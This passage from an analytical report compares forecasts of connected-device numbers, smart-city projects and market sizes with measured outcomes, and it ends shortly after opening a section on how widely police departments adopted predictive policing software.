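The most repeated forecast about connected devices was that there would be 50 billion by 2020. The actual total was a little over 21 billion including phones and computers, and about 11 billion without them. Unlike the opening of a driverless taxi service, the number of connected devices can't be observed directly. Analysts have to estimate it, and they disagree about what to include, so a fair check of the forecast needs figures that count the same kinds of devices.

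### Where the number came from

The number first drew attention through Hans Vestberg, the new chief executive of Ericsson, a Swedish maker of phone network equipment. Ericsson's *Transformation of people, business and society through broadband* (2010), a February press release about Vestberg's speech to a trade congress in Barcelona, discussed what "connecting 50 billion devices" would require. Two months later he gave shareholders the 2020 date, according to Ericsson's *CEO to shareholders* (2010). He offered no calculation, only the principle that everything that would benefit from being connected would be connected. Mehta's *Ericsson CEO* (2010) reported that, between the two speeches, Vestberg was arguing that wireless companies had badly underestimated their own industry. Both that belief and Ericsson's business of selling networks gave him reason to choose a high number.

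Ericsson's strategic marketing manager, Stephen Carson, told Rogerson in January 2020 that 50 billion had been a vision and not a prediction (*Why was the IoT vision so drastically wrong?*, 2020). Ericsson did use the word "vision" in 2010, but it headed the press release "50 billion connections 2020", which shareholders could reasonably have taken as a forecast.

A year after Vestberg, Dave Evans, chief futurist in the consulting arm of the internet router maker Cisco, published the same number in *The Internet of Things* (2011). He explicitly called it a prediction and gave a method. By 2016, according to IEEE Spectrum's *The Internet of Fewer Things* (2016), the figure had arguably done more than any other statistic to raise expectations of the industry. Evans was surprised that it had lasted so long and thought that people latch on to numbers they can hardly imagine. Its origins were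 already being confused, with RCR Wireless' *50B IoT devices connected by 2020* dating Vestberg's forecast to 2011 instead of 2010 and Cisco's to 2013 instead of 2011.

### Cisco's calculation

Evans started with 500 million connected devices in 2003, an estimate from the research firm Forrester. He took the growth rate from a Chinese study of internet routing data from December 2001 to December 2006, which found that the internet doubled in size every 5.32 years. He gave figures of 12.5 billion devices for 2010, 25 billion for 2015 and 50 billion for 2020. The 2015 and 2020 figures each double the previous one, with 5.32 years rounded down to five.

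The table compares his figures with what his stated doubling time gives from each starting point.

| Year | Evans's figure | Doubling every 5.32 years from 0.5 billion in 2003 | Doubling every 5.32 years from 12.5 billion in 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 12.5 billion | 1.2 billion | 12.5 billion |
| 2015 | 25 billion | 2.4 billion | 24 billion |
| 2020 | 50 billion | 4.6 billion | 46 billion |

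The 2010 figure does not follow from Evans's method, which assumes that the number of connected devices doubles every 5.32 years. Growing from 500 million in 2003 to 12.5 billion in 2010 means doubling every 18 months. Evans credited the rapid growth of smartphones and tablets and cited Cisco's own estimate for 2010, but he never explained why growth should then drop back to the slower rate. He defined the Internet of Things as the moment when connected things outnumbered people, and dated it to 2008 or 2009. At the 5.32-year rate from 2003, that moment would have come in about 2024.

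The growth rate is also a weak guide to the number of devices. Routing data measure the growth of the network rather than the number of gadgets people attach to it, and the study ended before the iPhone went on sale. Evans still presented 50 billion as cautious because it did not account for advances in technology. In an endnote he conceded that nobody could know the exact number, but called the estimate "appropriate for the purposes of this paper".

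Cisco's 2016 network forecast put the number of connected devices and connections at 16.3 billion in 2015, about a third below the 25 billion Evans had forecast. If that count and Cisco's earlier count of 12.5 billion for 2010 were both right, the total had grown by 30% in five years, when Evans had expected it to double. The 12.5 billion count may instead have been too high.

### How many devices there were in 2020

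IoT Analytics, a German research firm, gives the most useful figure because it counted both kinds of device. Its *State of the IoT 2020* (2020) put the total at 21.7 billion, made up of 10 billion phones, laptops and other computers and 11.7 billion IoT devices such as connected cars, smart speakers and factory equipment. The firm later cut the IoT count to 11.3 billion, as its *Connected IoT device market update* (2024) explains, lowering the total to 21.3 billion.

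Other counts of IoT devices are similar. Ericsson's November 2020 figure was 12.6 billion, according to the blog Telcommunicator (2020). Transforma Insights, a British firm, counted 7.6 billion at the end of 2019 (*Global IoT market to grow to 24.1 billion devices in 2030*, 2020) and 11.3 billion at the end of 2021 (*Global IoT connections to hit 29.4 billion in 2030*, 2022). If it counted the same way both times, its 2020 count would have been about 9 billion. Adding 10 billion phones and computers to each firm's count gives 19 to 23 billion, so the forecast of 50 billion was 2.2 to 2.6 times too high.

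Even so, people who checked the forecast around 2020 reported totals from 2 billion to 23 billion. The lowest came from the research firm GlobalData, whose article in Verdict compared the forecast 50 billion with "about 2 billion". Ericsson had counted 1.3 billion IoT devices on mobile phone networks at the end of 2019, according to IoT M2M Council's *Ericsson sees cellular IoT hitting 5bn connections by 2025* (2019). GlobalData said its forecasts also covered Wi-Fi and Bluetooth, but a total of 2 billion can include very few such devices, whereas IoT Analytics finds that those two technologies connect more than half of all IoT devices.

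Eseye, a company that sells connections for IoT devices, made headlines in January 2020 by putting the total at 9 billion. Carson objected that this figure covered only phone subscriptions, which stood at 8.7 billion. He added 1.7 billion machines on mobile networks and 12.5 billion other connections to reach nearly 23 billion. But Transforma's figures also imply about 9 billion IoT devices, so Eseye may have left the phones out.

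Differences in method widen the gap. Analysts usually add up several years of sales, subtract the devices that owners have probably thrown away, and guess how many of the rest ever go online. Bill Morelli of IHS Markit told IEEE Spectrum that about 90% of phones and similar devices are switched on, but perhaps only half of the internet-capable gadgets in cars are. Two firms with the same sales data could therefore publish quite different totals.

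The count depends most on whether it includes wired sensors. When a factory connects 33 sensors by cable to one gateway, IoT Analytics counts only the gateway. It counted 16.6 billion devices this way in 2023, and estimated that another 23.4 billion wired devices, such as sensors, cameras and smoke detectors, were connected through gateways. Adding these and about 10 billion phones and computers would bring the 2023 total to 50 billion, only three years late, but that comparison is too generous to the forecasters. Factories and office buildings were already full of wired sensors in 2010, so including them would have raised Evans's starting figure, and with it his forecast.

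### The rival forecasts and the cuts

Other forecasters published their own numbers throughout the period, some much higher than Ericsson's and Cisco's. One of the largest was IBM's forecast of 1 trillion devices by 2015, which RCR Wireless dated to 2010 and IEEE Spectrum to 2012. The table's last column divides each forecast by IoT Analytics' count for 2020, except IBM's, which it divides by Cisco's count for 2015. IoT Analytics counted 21.3 billion devices including phones and computers, and 11.3 billion without them.

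| Forecaster and year | Forecast for 2020 | What it covered | Forecast ÷ outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM, 2010 or 2012 | 1 trillion, by 2015 | "Connected devices" | About 60 |
| Ericsson, 2010 | 50 billion | All connections | 2.3 |
| Evans, Cisco, 2011 | 50 billion | All devices on the internet | 2.3 |
| Machina Research, 2011 | 12 billion | Probably without phones and computers | 1.1 |
| ABI Research, 2013 | 30 billion | Wireless devices | At least 1.4 |
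| Morgan Stanley, 2013 | 75 billion | Devices connected to the IoT | At least 3.5 |
| ABI Research, 2014 | 41 billion | Wireless devices | At least 1.9 |
| Intel, 2014 | 31 billion | Devices connected to the internet | 1.5 |
| Ericsson, 2015 | 26 billion | All connected devices | 1.2 |
| Gartner, 2015 | 20.8 billion | Without phones, tablets and computers | 1.8 |
| Cisco, 2016 | 26.3 billion | All connected devices and connections | 1.2 |
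| IDC, 2016 | 28.1 billion | Without phones, tablets and computers | 2.5 |
| IHS Markit, 2016 | 30.7 billion | Phones and computers included | 1.4 |

Forecasts rose until about 2014, then fell as 2020 approached. Evans had lowered his to 30 billion by 2016. Gartner cut its number at every revision, from 26 billion in 2013 to 25 billion in 2014, 20.8 billion in 2015 and 20.4 billion in 2017. RCR Wireless called Gartner's 20.8 billion the most conservative prediction on its list, but that figure excluded phones and computers. Allowing for that, it was further from the actual count than Cisco's 26.3 billion, which included them.

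Ericsson made its deepest cut to its forecast for IoT devices with their own connection to a mobile phone network. According to Hunn, in *Ericsson slashes cellular IoT device forecast by 20 billion*, these made up about 20 billion of the original 50 billion. Shortly before Christmas 2015, Ericsson lowered that part to about 1.3 billion, having realised that most devices would go online through Wi-Fi, Bluetooth or a cable to a nearby gateway. Ericsson's count reached 1.3 billion by the end of 2019, a year early. Ericsson had already replaced the 50 billion headline forecast with 26 billion in June 2015, though Hunn thought it had kept the original figure.

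Hunn also worked out why the industry might not have wanted to discuss the cut. Network operators hoped to earn about a dollar a month from each device, so 20 billion fewer devices meant roughly a quarter of a trillion dollars less revenue a year. They were expecting total revenue of $1.445 trillion in 2020. Janna Anderson of Elon University, who helped the Pew Internet Project survey more than 1,600 experts in 2013, similarly found that people who were marketing the technology, or whose income depended on it, were more likely to make enthusiastic predictions.

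Machina Research made the closest forecast in the table, 12 billion, and it also sold research to the industry, so a commercial interest did not force anyone to choose a large number. Its founder, Matt Hatton, recalls in *The Internet of Things Myth part 1* (2020) that the 50 billion forecast got the headlines because it was one of the larger ones.

### When 50 billion will arrive

Three firms that count in broadly similar ways nearly agree on the total at the end of 2025. Their figures appear in Ericsson's *IoT connections outlook*, IoT Business News' *State of IoT 2025* (2025), which carried IoT Analytics' numbers, and Transforma Insights' *Global IoT connections will grow from 21 billion in 2025* (2026). Where a firm's forecast stops just short of 50 billion, the table extends its growth rate. The last column assumes that phones and computers stay at about 10 billion, since IoT Analytics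 describes that market as nearly saturated.

| Firm | IoT devices at the end of 2025 | Year IoT devices alone pass 50 billion | Year all devices pass 50 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ericsson | 22.3 billion | 2032 | 2030 |
| IoT Analytics | 21.1 billion | By 2035 | 2031 |
| Transforma Insights | 21 billion | 2036 | 2033 |

Vestberg and Evans both forecast the total number of connected devices, so the last column is the fair comparison. Vestberg allowed ten years for the total to reach 50 billion, and it will probably take 20 to 23, an overrun ratio of 2.0 to 2.3. Evans made the forecast a year later, which gives 2.1 to 2.4. Even if the total reached that number this year, Vestberg's ratio would be 1.6. These ratios are close to those of the carmakers and technology companies, whose median promise took at least twice as long as they had said.

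The new dates are also forecasts, and the firms that made them have a mixed record. In 2018 IoT Analytics forecast 21.5 billion IoT devices for 2025, which was only 400 million too high. But in 2020 it raised the forecast to 30.9 billion because of growth in China and sales of smart speakers and fitness trackers, and that was 46% too high. Transforma's 2020 forecast was too low. It predicted 24.1 billion devices in 2030, but by its own count the world was most of the way there by the end of 2025. Ericsson has done well since it started publishing proper estimates. It expected 5 billion IoT devices on mobile networks by 2025, and there were 4.5 billion.

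Other firms still use much narrower definitions. Saunders (2026), in *Operators must adapt their strategies to capture growing high-bandwidth IoT connectivity revenue*, puts the 2025 total at just over 4 billion and expects 8 billion in 2034, far below 50 billion. The 2025 figure is close to Ericsson's count for mobile networks alone.

### Why there were fewer devices

Hatton, who wrote a book about the shortfall with fellow industry veteran William Webb, blames it on the belief that everything that could be connected would be. Trade shows were full of connected wine bottles, toasters and dental floss, and forecasters took them seriously, but buyers got little use from such products and would not pay extra for them. GlobalData similarly wrote in Verdict that early forecasters assumed everything would be connected once networks reached everywhere. RCR Wireless reported that Cisco's figure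 depended on connecting tyres, roads, supermarket shelves and cattle. The guess about shelves looks sound, because Transforma expects electronic price labels to help make stock control one of the two largest uses of IoT devices by 2035.

Hatton's point about replacement explains why even useful products spread slowly. People change their phones every two or three years but keep lights and music systems for much longer. If a product lasts 15 years and every new one sold from 2010 onwards had been connected, only about two-thirds of those in use would have been connected by 2020. In fact, most new ones were not. Litman used the same arithmetic in his forecasts for driverless cars. Some early buyers regretted their purchases because manufacturers stopped supporting garage doors and lighting systems, which left them useless. Others worried about security after hackers took control of a Jeep Cherokee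 in 2015.

Carson also attributed Ericsson's error to its assumption that nearly everyone would have about ten connected devices, which proved true in many rich countries but not in Africa and other poorer places. That assumption would have been odd even in 2010, and Africa alone can't account for the shortfall, because ten devices for each of its roughly 1.3 billion people would have added 13 billion, about half of it.

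Evans had named power supply and standards among the main obstacles, but wrote that it was "only a matter of time" before the industry dealt with them. Doing so took most of the decade. Remote sensors such as water meters need a radio network that uses very little power, because changing the batteries in a million of them is impractical. Mobile operators launched such networks only in 2017 and 2018, according to GlobalData. By then, as Hunn had warned in 2016, about half a dozen major standards and as many minor ones were competing. Each needed its own chips and networks, so a customer who chose a standard that failed might have to replace all their equipment.

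These delays hurt the operators more than they affected the total. Low-power networks connected 423 million devices in 2020, up from 10 million in 2015. Ten times as many devices would still have filled only about a seventh of the gap of nearly 29 billion. Shortfalls in government-mandated devices mattered even less. Hatton notes that by 2020 the European Union was 200 million smart meters short of its original plans, and that delays to emergency-call systems in cars had reduced the total by up to another 100 million devices. Together these make up about 1% of the gap. City sensor projects also fell short of expectations, partly because of tight budgets.

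Cost was a broader problem. GlobalData lists installation costs, a shortage of expertise and managers' doubts about the return as obstacles. Even when a sensor is cheap, someone has to pay to install it, connect it and use the data. Most of the missing devices probably went unconnected because nobody had a good enough reason to connect them.

### What the devices were worth

Counting devices may be the wrong test, since a million price labels matter less than a million heart monitors. In 2015 McKinsey's research institute estimated economic value instead, forecasting that connected devices could be worth between $3.9 trillion and $11.1 trillion a year by 2025, including benefits to consumers that never appear as revenue. In a 2021 review, McKinsey put the value in 2020 at only $1.6 trillion, which would have had to multiply by 2.4 by 2025 to reach even the bottom of the 2015 range. The review's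 new range for 2030 was $5.5 trillion to $12.6 trillion, which put McKinsey's most optimistic case nearly five years behind the 2015 forecast.

Revenue forecasts have fallen further than device forecasts. In 2020 Transforma expected 24.1 billion devices to generate $1.5 trillion in 2030, or about $62 each. Its 2026 forecast implies about 32 billion devices and $565 billion in 2030, or about $18 each, although it may have changed what it counts as revenue. IoT Analytics reported that by 2023 Google, Bosch, SAP and IBM had all announced that they would close software platforms for managing connected devices, partly because the platforms made too little money.

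## Smart cities: new towns, city programmes and market forecasts

Vestberg's forecast of 50 billion devices used a unit that people can try to count, but forecasts about smart cities often had no such unit. *Smart Cities and the Internet of Everything* (Clarke, 2013), a white paper that Cisco sponsored, called smart-city development "a question of when not if", a claim that no outcome could prove wrong. Developers of new towns and governments with programmes for existing cities were more specific, giving target populations, budgets and dates. Market researchers forecast sums of money and numbers of cities, but each firm used its own definition of a smart city, and whether their forecasts were right depends mostly on those definitions.

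### New towns

| Project | Residents planned | Budget | First completion date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masdar City, Abu Dhabi | 40,000 | $22 billion | 2016 | About 6,000 residents; completion now due in 2030 |
| Songdo business district, South Korea | About 65,000 | $35–40 billion | About 2015 | Still had empty plots years later |
| Songdo, the whole district | About 265,000 | No single figure | No single date | More than 200,000 residents |
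| Quayside, Toronto | About 2,500 homes | C$1.3 billion from the developer | No single date | Cancelled in 2020 with no homes built |

Abu Dhabi started Masdar City in 2006, near its airport, as a town that would emit no carbon and produce no waste. The plan, completion dates and budget in the table come from World Construction Network. An early announcement on Khalifa University's website also forecast more than 70,000 jobs. By February 2012 the completion date had already slipped to 2025, according to CleanTechnica's *Masdar City to be Complete by 2025?* (2012). If the developers finish in 2030, the overrun ratio will be 2.4, but they would have to attract some 34,000 more residents in four years, after attracting 6,000 in twenty.

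Masdar has attracted companies more easily than residents. RIBA Journal reports more than 1,000 companies there, about two-thirds of the 1,500 planned, and describes the resident population as modest. Masdar has become a business park with some flats, which is not what its developers forecast.

The resident count comes from fDi Intelligence, which also reports that Abu Dhabi's government has invested $15 billion in the town. On those figures, the developers have spent about two-thirds of the original budget to house 15% of the planned residents. The comparison may be unfair, because in 2008 Abu Dhabi pledged the same $15 billion to the whole Masdar clean-energy venture, which included the town. The same article notes that only a few of the Gulf's planned cities have really got going, so Masdar is one of the more successful.

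Masdar's leaders now make safer forecasts. In March 2026 Al Breiki, speaking for the project, told Aletihad (2026) that by 2030 Masdar would be "larger in scale, broader in reach, and deeper in impact". It will almost certainly be larger, since 13 buildings were under construction when RIBA Journal visited.

Songdo stands on land that South Korea reclaimed from the sea at Incheon. The American developer Gale International and the Korean builder POSCO planned a business district there of about 600 hectares, with sensors in the streets and pipes that suck household rubbish from the buildings. The "smart city" in the headlines is this business district, which covers about a ninth of the wider Songdo district. The wider district has its own population target, and journalists usually quote its population figures.

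Songdo's record looks very different depending on which area's plan its population is compared with. The whole district has 200,000 residents, which is about three times the number planned for the business district but about three-quarters of the number planned for the whole district. Some press reports made Songdo look much emptier by comparing its residents with 300,000, the number of people the developers expected to work in the business district or commute to it. When residents and plans are compared for the same area, Songdo is the most successful new town in the table. This is weaker evidence that technology attracts people, because Songdo also offered new flats, parks and good schools within reach of Seoul, and the flats would have sold without any sensors.

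In Toronto the forecasts were never tested. In October 2017 Waterfront Toronto, a public agency, chose Sidewalk Labs, a sister company of Google, to plan a neighbourhood on 12 acres of old port land called Quayside. Sidewalk Labs published its plan in June 2019, proposing timber towers, heated pavements and tunnels for delivery robots. It also proposed extending its ideas to 190 acres, which it predicted would create 44,000 jobs there by 2040. The company withdrew in May 2020.

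### Columbus, Ohio

In June 2016 Columbus beat 77 other cities to win the US Department of Transportation's Smart City Challenge. The department put up $40 million, and the investment company of Paul Allen, Microsoft's co-founder, added $10 million. The City of Columbus' *Columbus Smart City Application* described the vision as a city "beautiful, healthy, and prosperous for all". The city's early working plans listed about 15 projects, which the team had cut to eight by the time the grant ended in 2021.

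| Planned project | Result by 2021 |
|---|---|
| Trip-planning app, Pivot | About 1,100 downloads and 447 trips |
| Rides to prenatal appointments | 143 participants |
| Navigation app for people with cognitive disabilities | Pilot with a few dozen users |
| Hubs with travel kiosks and shared bikes | Six hubs |
| Driverless shuttles | About 16,000 rides on a downtown loop; second route carried passengers for two weeks |
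| Cars and traffic signals that exchange warnings | About 1,000 vehicles and 85 junctions |
| App for finding and paying for parking | In service |
| Shared platform for city data | In service |
| One payment account for all transport | Dropped |
| Lorries driving in automated convoys | Dropped |

The city also dropped plans for smart street lighting, for managing delivery bays and for guiding lorry drivers to free parking.

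The programme did fairly well on deployment, since the engineers delivered most of what was left on the list, but badly on adoption. The download figure comes from the programme's final report, which AMPO, an association of American regional planning bodies, cited when it interviewed the team. Smart Columbus, the city office in charge, reports 447 trips, made "amidst the pandemic". The pandemic is a fair excuse for an app meant for people travelling downtown in 2020, but that is still less than one trip for every two downloads, in a metropolitan area of about two million people.

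The prenatal project did much better for the people it reached. Its participants were all on Medicaid, the public insurance scheme for people with low incomes, and their median number of trips rose from two to 19. They booked cars through an app, a website or a call centre. The service did not need a smart city, and it was probably the most useful thing the programme did.

The shuttles followed a similar course to driverless cars, on a smaller scale. In February 2020 a shuttle on the second route braked sharply at low speed and a passenger fell from her seat. The federal road-safety regulator then suspended passenger service on the maker's shuttles nationwide, and Columbus used its vehicles to deliver food boxes instead. In June 2021 Smart Columbus (2021) published a supporter's claim that Columbus "now leads the nation in autonomous vehicle deployment", although Waymo had by then been carrying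 the public around Phoenix in cars without drivers for eight months.

The same announcement credited regional investments with an economic impact of nearly $720 million and 3,870 jobs. Those investments came from many organisations, including the state's transport department, Ohio State University and the local electricity company. Many of them would have spent much of the money anyway, so the figures don't measure what the $50 million achieved. Allen's part of the award had a clearer aim, to get people in the region to buy about 3,200 electric cars, and they bought slightly more.

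### India's Smart Cities Mission

India's government launched its Smart Cities Mission on 25 June 2015 to cover 100 cities in five years, and later extended the deadline several times. According to the Lok Sabha Secretariat's *Smart cities mission* (2024), the ministry had moved the deadline from June 2023 to June 2024 but still expected 400 projects to run past December 2024. Central funding stopped in March 2025.

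| Date | Projects finished | Projects under way or finished | Share finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 7,352 | 8,066 | 91% |
| 20 January 2025 | 7,480 | 8,058 | 93% |
| 1 March 2026 | 7,784 | 8,064 | 97% |
| 31 March 2026 | 7,790 | 8,064 | 97% |

These are official figures. The last row comes from the Ministry of Housing and Urban Affairs' *Smart cities infrastructure* (2026), and the earlier figures come from the Press Information Bureau's *Smart Cities Mission*, a 2025 ministerial answer to the Rajya Sabha (the upper house of parliament), and Daily Excelsior's *Nation Was Sold A Half-Baked Scheme*. Because 274 projects were still unfinished in 2026, the overrun ratio is at least 2.2, counting from the launch. However, the government chose the cities in rounds and gave each one five years from its selection. The last city joined in 2018, so its ratio is at least 1.6.

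The mission's 97% completion rate came late and overstates its success, partly because most cities still had work to finish. Construction World's *Centre* reported that 13 cities had completed everything at about the start of 2025, and Organiser's *Smart Cities Mission update* (2026) put the number at only 31 a year later.

A bigger problem is that the list of projects kept changing. The cities originally proposed 5,151 projects worth 2.05 trillion rupees. The final list is longer but worth only 1.65 trillion rupees, about $19 billion at early 2025 exchange rates. The completed projects are worth 76% of the value first proposed. Some of the reduction came late. NBM&CW's *Smart Cities Mission surpasses ₹1.71 lakh-cr in Work Orders* reported 7,959 projects worth 1.71 trillion rupees, and the list later gained about a hundred projects but lost about 60 billion rupees in value.

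State-level audits show how that happened. In Chennai, auditors found that the city's smart-city company had dropped eight of its 48 planned projects without good reason, including a traffic management system and remote monitoring of street lights, and had carried out 20 that were not in the plan. The company completed 49 projects, all of which presumably count towards the national total. Only five were genuine city-wide solutions, according to DT Next, which reported the audit in September 2026. The company also restored a water tank and built a suspension bridge beside it.

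The harshest audit is the Comptroller and Auditor General of India's *Implementation of Smart City Mission* (2026), which covers seven cities in the state of Karnataka up to June 2024. The cities had met 68 of their 135 goals and abandoned 160 of their 544 original projects. State officials replied that it was impractical to expect one mission to meet such long-term goals, which is probably true, but the cities had chosen the goals themselves.

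Auditors also checked whether finished projects worked. One city had laid nearly six kilometres of water pipe in new ducts, but its pressure rating was wrong for the supply network, so it was unusable. In another, buildings worth 626 million rupees, including a renovated hospital and a fish market, had stood idle for more than two years. Completion figures cannot reveal such cases because they are based on the cities' own reports.

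The mission's most distinctive technology was the integrated command and control centre, a room where staff can watch a city's cameras, buses, street lights and sensors on one dashboard. These centres were the closest thing in the mission to what IBM and Cisco had been selling. In Karnataka the centres were running below their potential. The police had not connected their cameras, a bus operator had not supplied its routes, and five years after signing the contract for a shared data centre, the state had spent less than a third of the money.

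The audits probably make the mission look worse than it was, since auditors look for faults. Cities claimed 99% of the 480 billion rupees that the central government had set aside, and reported using 98% of what they received. They also built 713 kilometres of cycle track and more than 9,000 classrooms with digital equipment. But in March 2026, eleven years into the world's largest smart-city programme, the opposition leader Rahul Gandhi asked in parliament how many cities had become smart and by what measure. The minister did not give a number, but listed money spent and projects completed, and said that the mission had never aimed to develop whole cities.

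### Trillion-dollar markets and 88 smart cities

Market researchers had promised to count both the money and the cities.

| Forecaster | Date | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| IHS | July 2014 | Just over $12 billion invested in 2025; at least 88 smart cities |
| Frost & Sullivan | November 2014 | $1.565 trillion market in 2020; over 26 smart cities in 2025 |
| Global Industry Analysts | March 2016 | $1.2 trillion by 2020 |
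| Research and Markets | May 2016 | $758 billion by 2020 |
| Frost & Sullivan | 2019 | $1.56 trillion by 2025 |
| Frost & Sullivan | October 2020 | $2.46 trillion by 2025 |

Frost & Sullivan (2014) forecast the 2020 market figure that speakers at smart-city conferences usually rounded to $1.5 trillion. Global Industry Analysts' *The Global Market for Smart Cities is Projected to Reach US$1.2 Trillion* (2016) and Research and Markets' *Smart Cities Market 2016* (2016) gave rival estimates for the same year, and the highest of the three was twice the lowest. IHS's figure for 2025, reported in Consulting-Specifying Engineer's *Smart cities to rise fourfold in number from 2013 to 2025*, was less than a hundredth of Frost & Sullivan's for 2020, a gap so large that the two firms were not measuring the same thing.

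Frost & Sullivan's total covered energy, buildings, healthcare, transport and government services, so it could include much of what any modern economy buys. IDC, a rival firm, counted spending on smart-city initiatives and expected nearly $124 billion in 2020, about a thirteenth as much. The gap doesn't prove Frost & Sullivan wrong, because IDC left out most of what Frost & Sullivan included. Frost & Sullivan's own later work is better evidence. Its presentation *Smart Cities* (2019) moved the same $1.56 trillion to 2025, which the company would hardly have done if it thought the market was about to reach that figure on time. About a year later, *Smart Cities to Create Business Opportunities Worth $2.46 Trillion by 2025* (2020) raised the 2025 total by more than half. Outsiders can't tell which of these totals came true.

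The forecasts of how many cities would be smart look easier to check, and both firms defined the term. Frost & Sullivan required a smart city to have plans and projects in at least five of eight areas, such as energy, mobility and governance. IHS, whose forecast Moyo (2014) dates to July of that year, used a looser definition that included any city that had deployed, or was just piloting, technology that integrated three or more areas of city life.

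On a loose reading of IHS's test, its forecast of at least 88 smart cities was correct but far too low. According to the Press Information Bureau, all 100 cities in India's mission had city-wide technology projects, and the mission as a whole covered transport, energy, water and administration. Most of those cities would pass with a few pilots, and IHS had expected only 32 smart cities in all of Asia and the Pacific. On a strict reading, the word "integrated" excludes many of them. The seven Karnataka cities, whose command centres could not get data from the police or the buses, would have trouble qualifying. The forecast may therefore have been exceeded several times over or missed, and no published list of the original 21 cities shows which reading IHS meant. By 2018 its successor, IHS Markit, was tracking more than 1,015 smart city projects, according to the US Conference of Mayors' *2018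 Smart Cities Report* (2018). Projects are more sensible to count, but a count of projects can't be used to score a forecast about cities.

The same gap makes more detailed forecasts impossible to judge. In March 2014, ABI Research's *Intelligent Transportation Key Technology Enabler of Smart Cities* (2014) put the "penetration" of autonomous vehicles in smart cities at 20% by 2025. If that meant a fifth of the cars, it was far too high. If it meant that a fifth of smart cities would have some autonomous vehicles, and there were about 88 smart cities, then the forecast was for about 18 cities, close to the roughly 20 where the IEA counted robotaxis at the end of 2025.

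Gartner (2015) forecast that smart cities would use 9.7 billion connected things by 2020, with 81% of them in homes and commercial buildings. The forecast counted a household thermostat as part of a smart city if the home was in one.

### Why the plans slipped

Most of the new towns' problems came from property development. The developer of a new town has to pay for roads, drains and networks before anybody lives there, and recovers the money by selling land and buildings. If the market falls, sales stop after the money has been spent. The 2008 financial crisis cut Masdar's budget by $2.2 billion. In 2010, with two passenger stations open, the developers gave up on extending a network of driverless pods beneath the streets because it meant raising the whole town on a platform. Masdar's managers have since rewritten the master plan so that the town grows only as fast as tenants and investors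 want. In Songdo the flats sold much better than the offices, and work on the business district stalled for about three years from 2015 while Gale and POSCO fought over who owed the taxes on their profits.

Existing cities struggled to cover running costs. A grant pays for equipment once, but sensors and dashboards need staff, repairs and software licences every year. When Smart City Mission funding ended, Indian cities had to find that money themselves. Hindustan Times' *Smart City Mission funds likely to run out by September* (July 2026) described the command centres as under severe strain. Columbus turned to broadband after its grant ended, and its pilot had signed up 25 of a planned 300 families when AMPO interviewed the team.

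Procurement was slow even when funding was available. In Karnataka, only 45 of 645 contracts went out within the set time, partly because the companies the cities had created to speed up work still needed government approval for technical decisions. In Haryana, auditors found that two cities had planned 167 projects, started 112 and finished 45 on time, with delays of up to 1,506 days, according to NewsDrum. ThePrint's *Poor planning, deficient finance mgmt result in delayed projects in Patna* reported that some of the city's projects were never feasible. Delay harms software more than roads, and the Comptroller and Auditor General of India recommended that applications should stay supported until the contract ends.

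Privacy concerns stopped fewer projects than news coverage suggests, but they mattered a lot in Toronto. Sidewalk Labs wanted sensors throughout the neighbourhood it planned there. Ann Cavoukian, a former Ontario privacy commissioner whom the company had hired as an adviser, resigned in October 2018 because other companies collecting data would not have to remove identifying details. The Canadian Civil Liberties Association sued the following spring. Residents started a campaign called Block Sidewalk after the press learned that Sidewalk Labs hoped for a share of future property taxes.

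When Sidewalk Labs withdrew, its chief executive, Dan Doctoroff, said the pandemic's effect on Toronto's property market had made the 12-acre project financially unviable without giving up core parts of the plan. The pandemic and the project's critics probably both contributed. In October 2019, under pressure from critics, Waterfront Toronto had limited the company to 6% of the land in its plan, which left the project much less able to absorb a bad year. Objections to surveillance also led San Diego's mayor to switch off cameras in about 3,200 street lights in 2020. Cities in India's Smart Cities Mission installed more than 84,000 cameras with little organised resistance, so privacy objections can't explain the delays there.

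### Technology that spread without the label

A defender of the forecasters could answer that this evidence is about the "smart city" label, and that much of the technology spread without it. Few people who use the technology would say they live in a smart city, but most large cities in rich countries now have some traffic signals that respond to sensors, bus times on phones, LED street lights, and water or electricity meters that send in their own readings. Police departments also bought crime-forecasting software.

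Electricity meters are the best test case because counts are available. Barcelona, one of the cities most often praised as smart, had about 19,500 smart meters in selected areas by the mid-2010s. The Australian state of Victoria, which almost nobody calls smart, had installed more than 2.5 million by early 2014 and completed over 90% of its programme. The figure appears in the same Frost & Sullivan press release as the $1.565 trillion forecast. Victoria installed so many because its government ordered electricity companies to replace the meters in nearly every home and small business, in rural areas as well as in Melbourne.

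The reply is partly right. Forecasts in 2014 that digital equipment would spread through city services were correct, and a broad enough market total would include that equipment. But the reply does not apply to Masdar or Toronto, where developers promised a place rather than a collection of gadgets, and it offers little support for the vision of a city running on one connected system. Victoria's programme was also poor value for the consumers who paid for it. The state's auditor-general reported in 2015 that they had been charged more than A$2 billion for the meters, and that an official estimate had put their net loss over the life of the programme at A$319 million.

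## Predictive policing: adoption, accuracy and effect on crime

Crime-forecasting software is easier to check than most smart-city products. PredPol, the best-known system, marked the small squares of a city where it predicted particular crimes on each police shift, so one department could receive tens of thousands of dated forecasts a year. People also predicted that police departments would adopt the software, that it would find crime better than human analysts, and that it would reduce crime.

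The early evidence that predictive policing reduced crime was thin. The National Institute of Justice, the research agency of the US Department of Justice, promoted the case of Richmond, Virginia, where police used data on gunfire from past New Year's Eves to decide where to place officers on the last night of 2003. Random gunfire fell by 47% and weapons seizures rose by 246%. But this was one night in one city, with no comparison area. Cities are also most likely to try something new after an unusually bad year, when some improvement is likely anyway.

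An IBM advertisement showed an officer reaching a convenience store just in time to deter a robber. William Bratton, who had led the police in New York and Los Angeles, made a more modest claim in 2011, calling predictive policing "hot-spot policing, significantly enhanced by technology" (quoted in Ratcliffe, Taylor, Askey and colleagues, 2020, *The Philadelphia predictive policing experiment*). Hot-spot policing concentrates patrols on the few places with the most crime, which police can find with an ordinary map of past reports. Bratton's description sets a harder test, because the software has to predict crime better than that map.

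### How many departments adopted it

In 2014 the Police Executive Research Forum, an association of police chiefs mostly from larger departments, published the most quoted forecast of adoption. Of about 200 departments surveyed, 38% said they already used predictive policing, and 70% expected to use it within two to five years.

A better survey that year found far fewer users. *Research on the Impact of Technology on Policing Strategy* (Strom, 2016) reported on this survey, which the same association helped to run. It asked specifically about predictive analytics software, with answers weighted to represent all American police agencies. Later figures come from surveys of Michigan officials by the University of Michigan's centre for local policy.

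| Survey | Who answered | Using it | Expecting to start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police Executive Research Forum, published 2014 | About 200 departments | 38% | 70% using it within two to five years |
| Strom, 2014 | All US agencies | 4% | A further 15% within two years |
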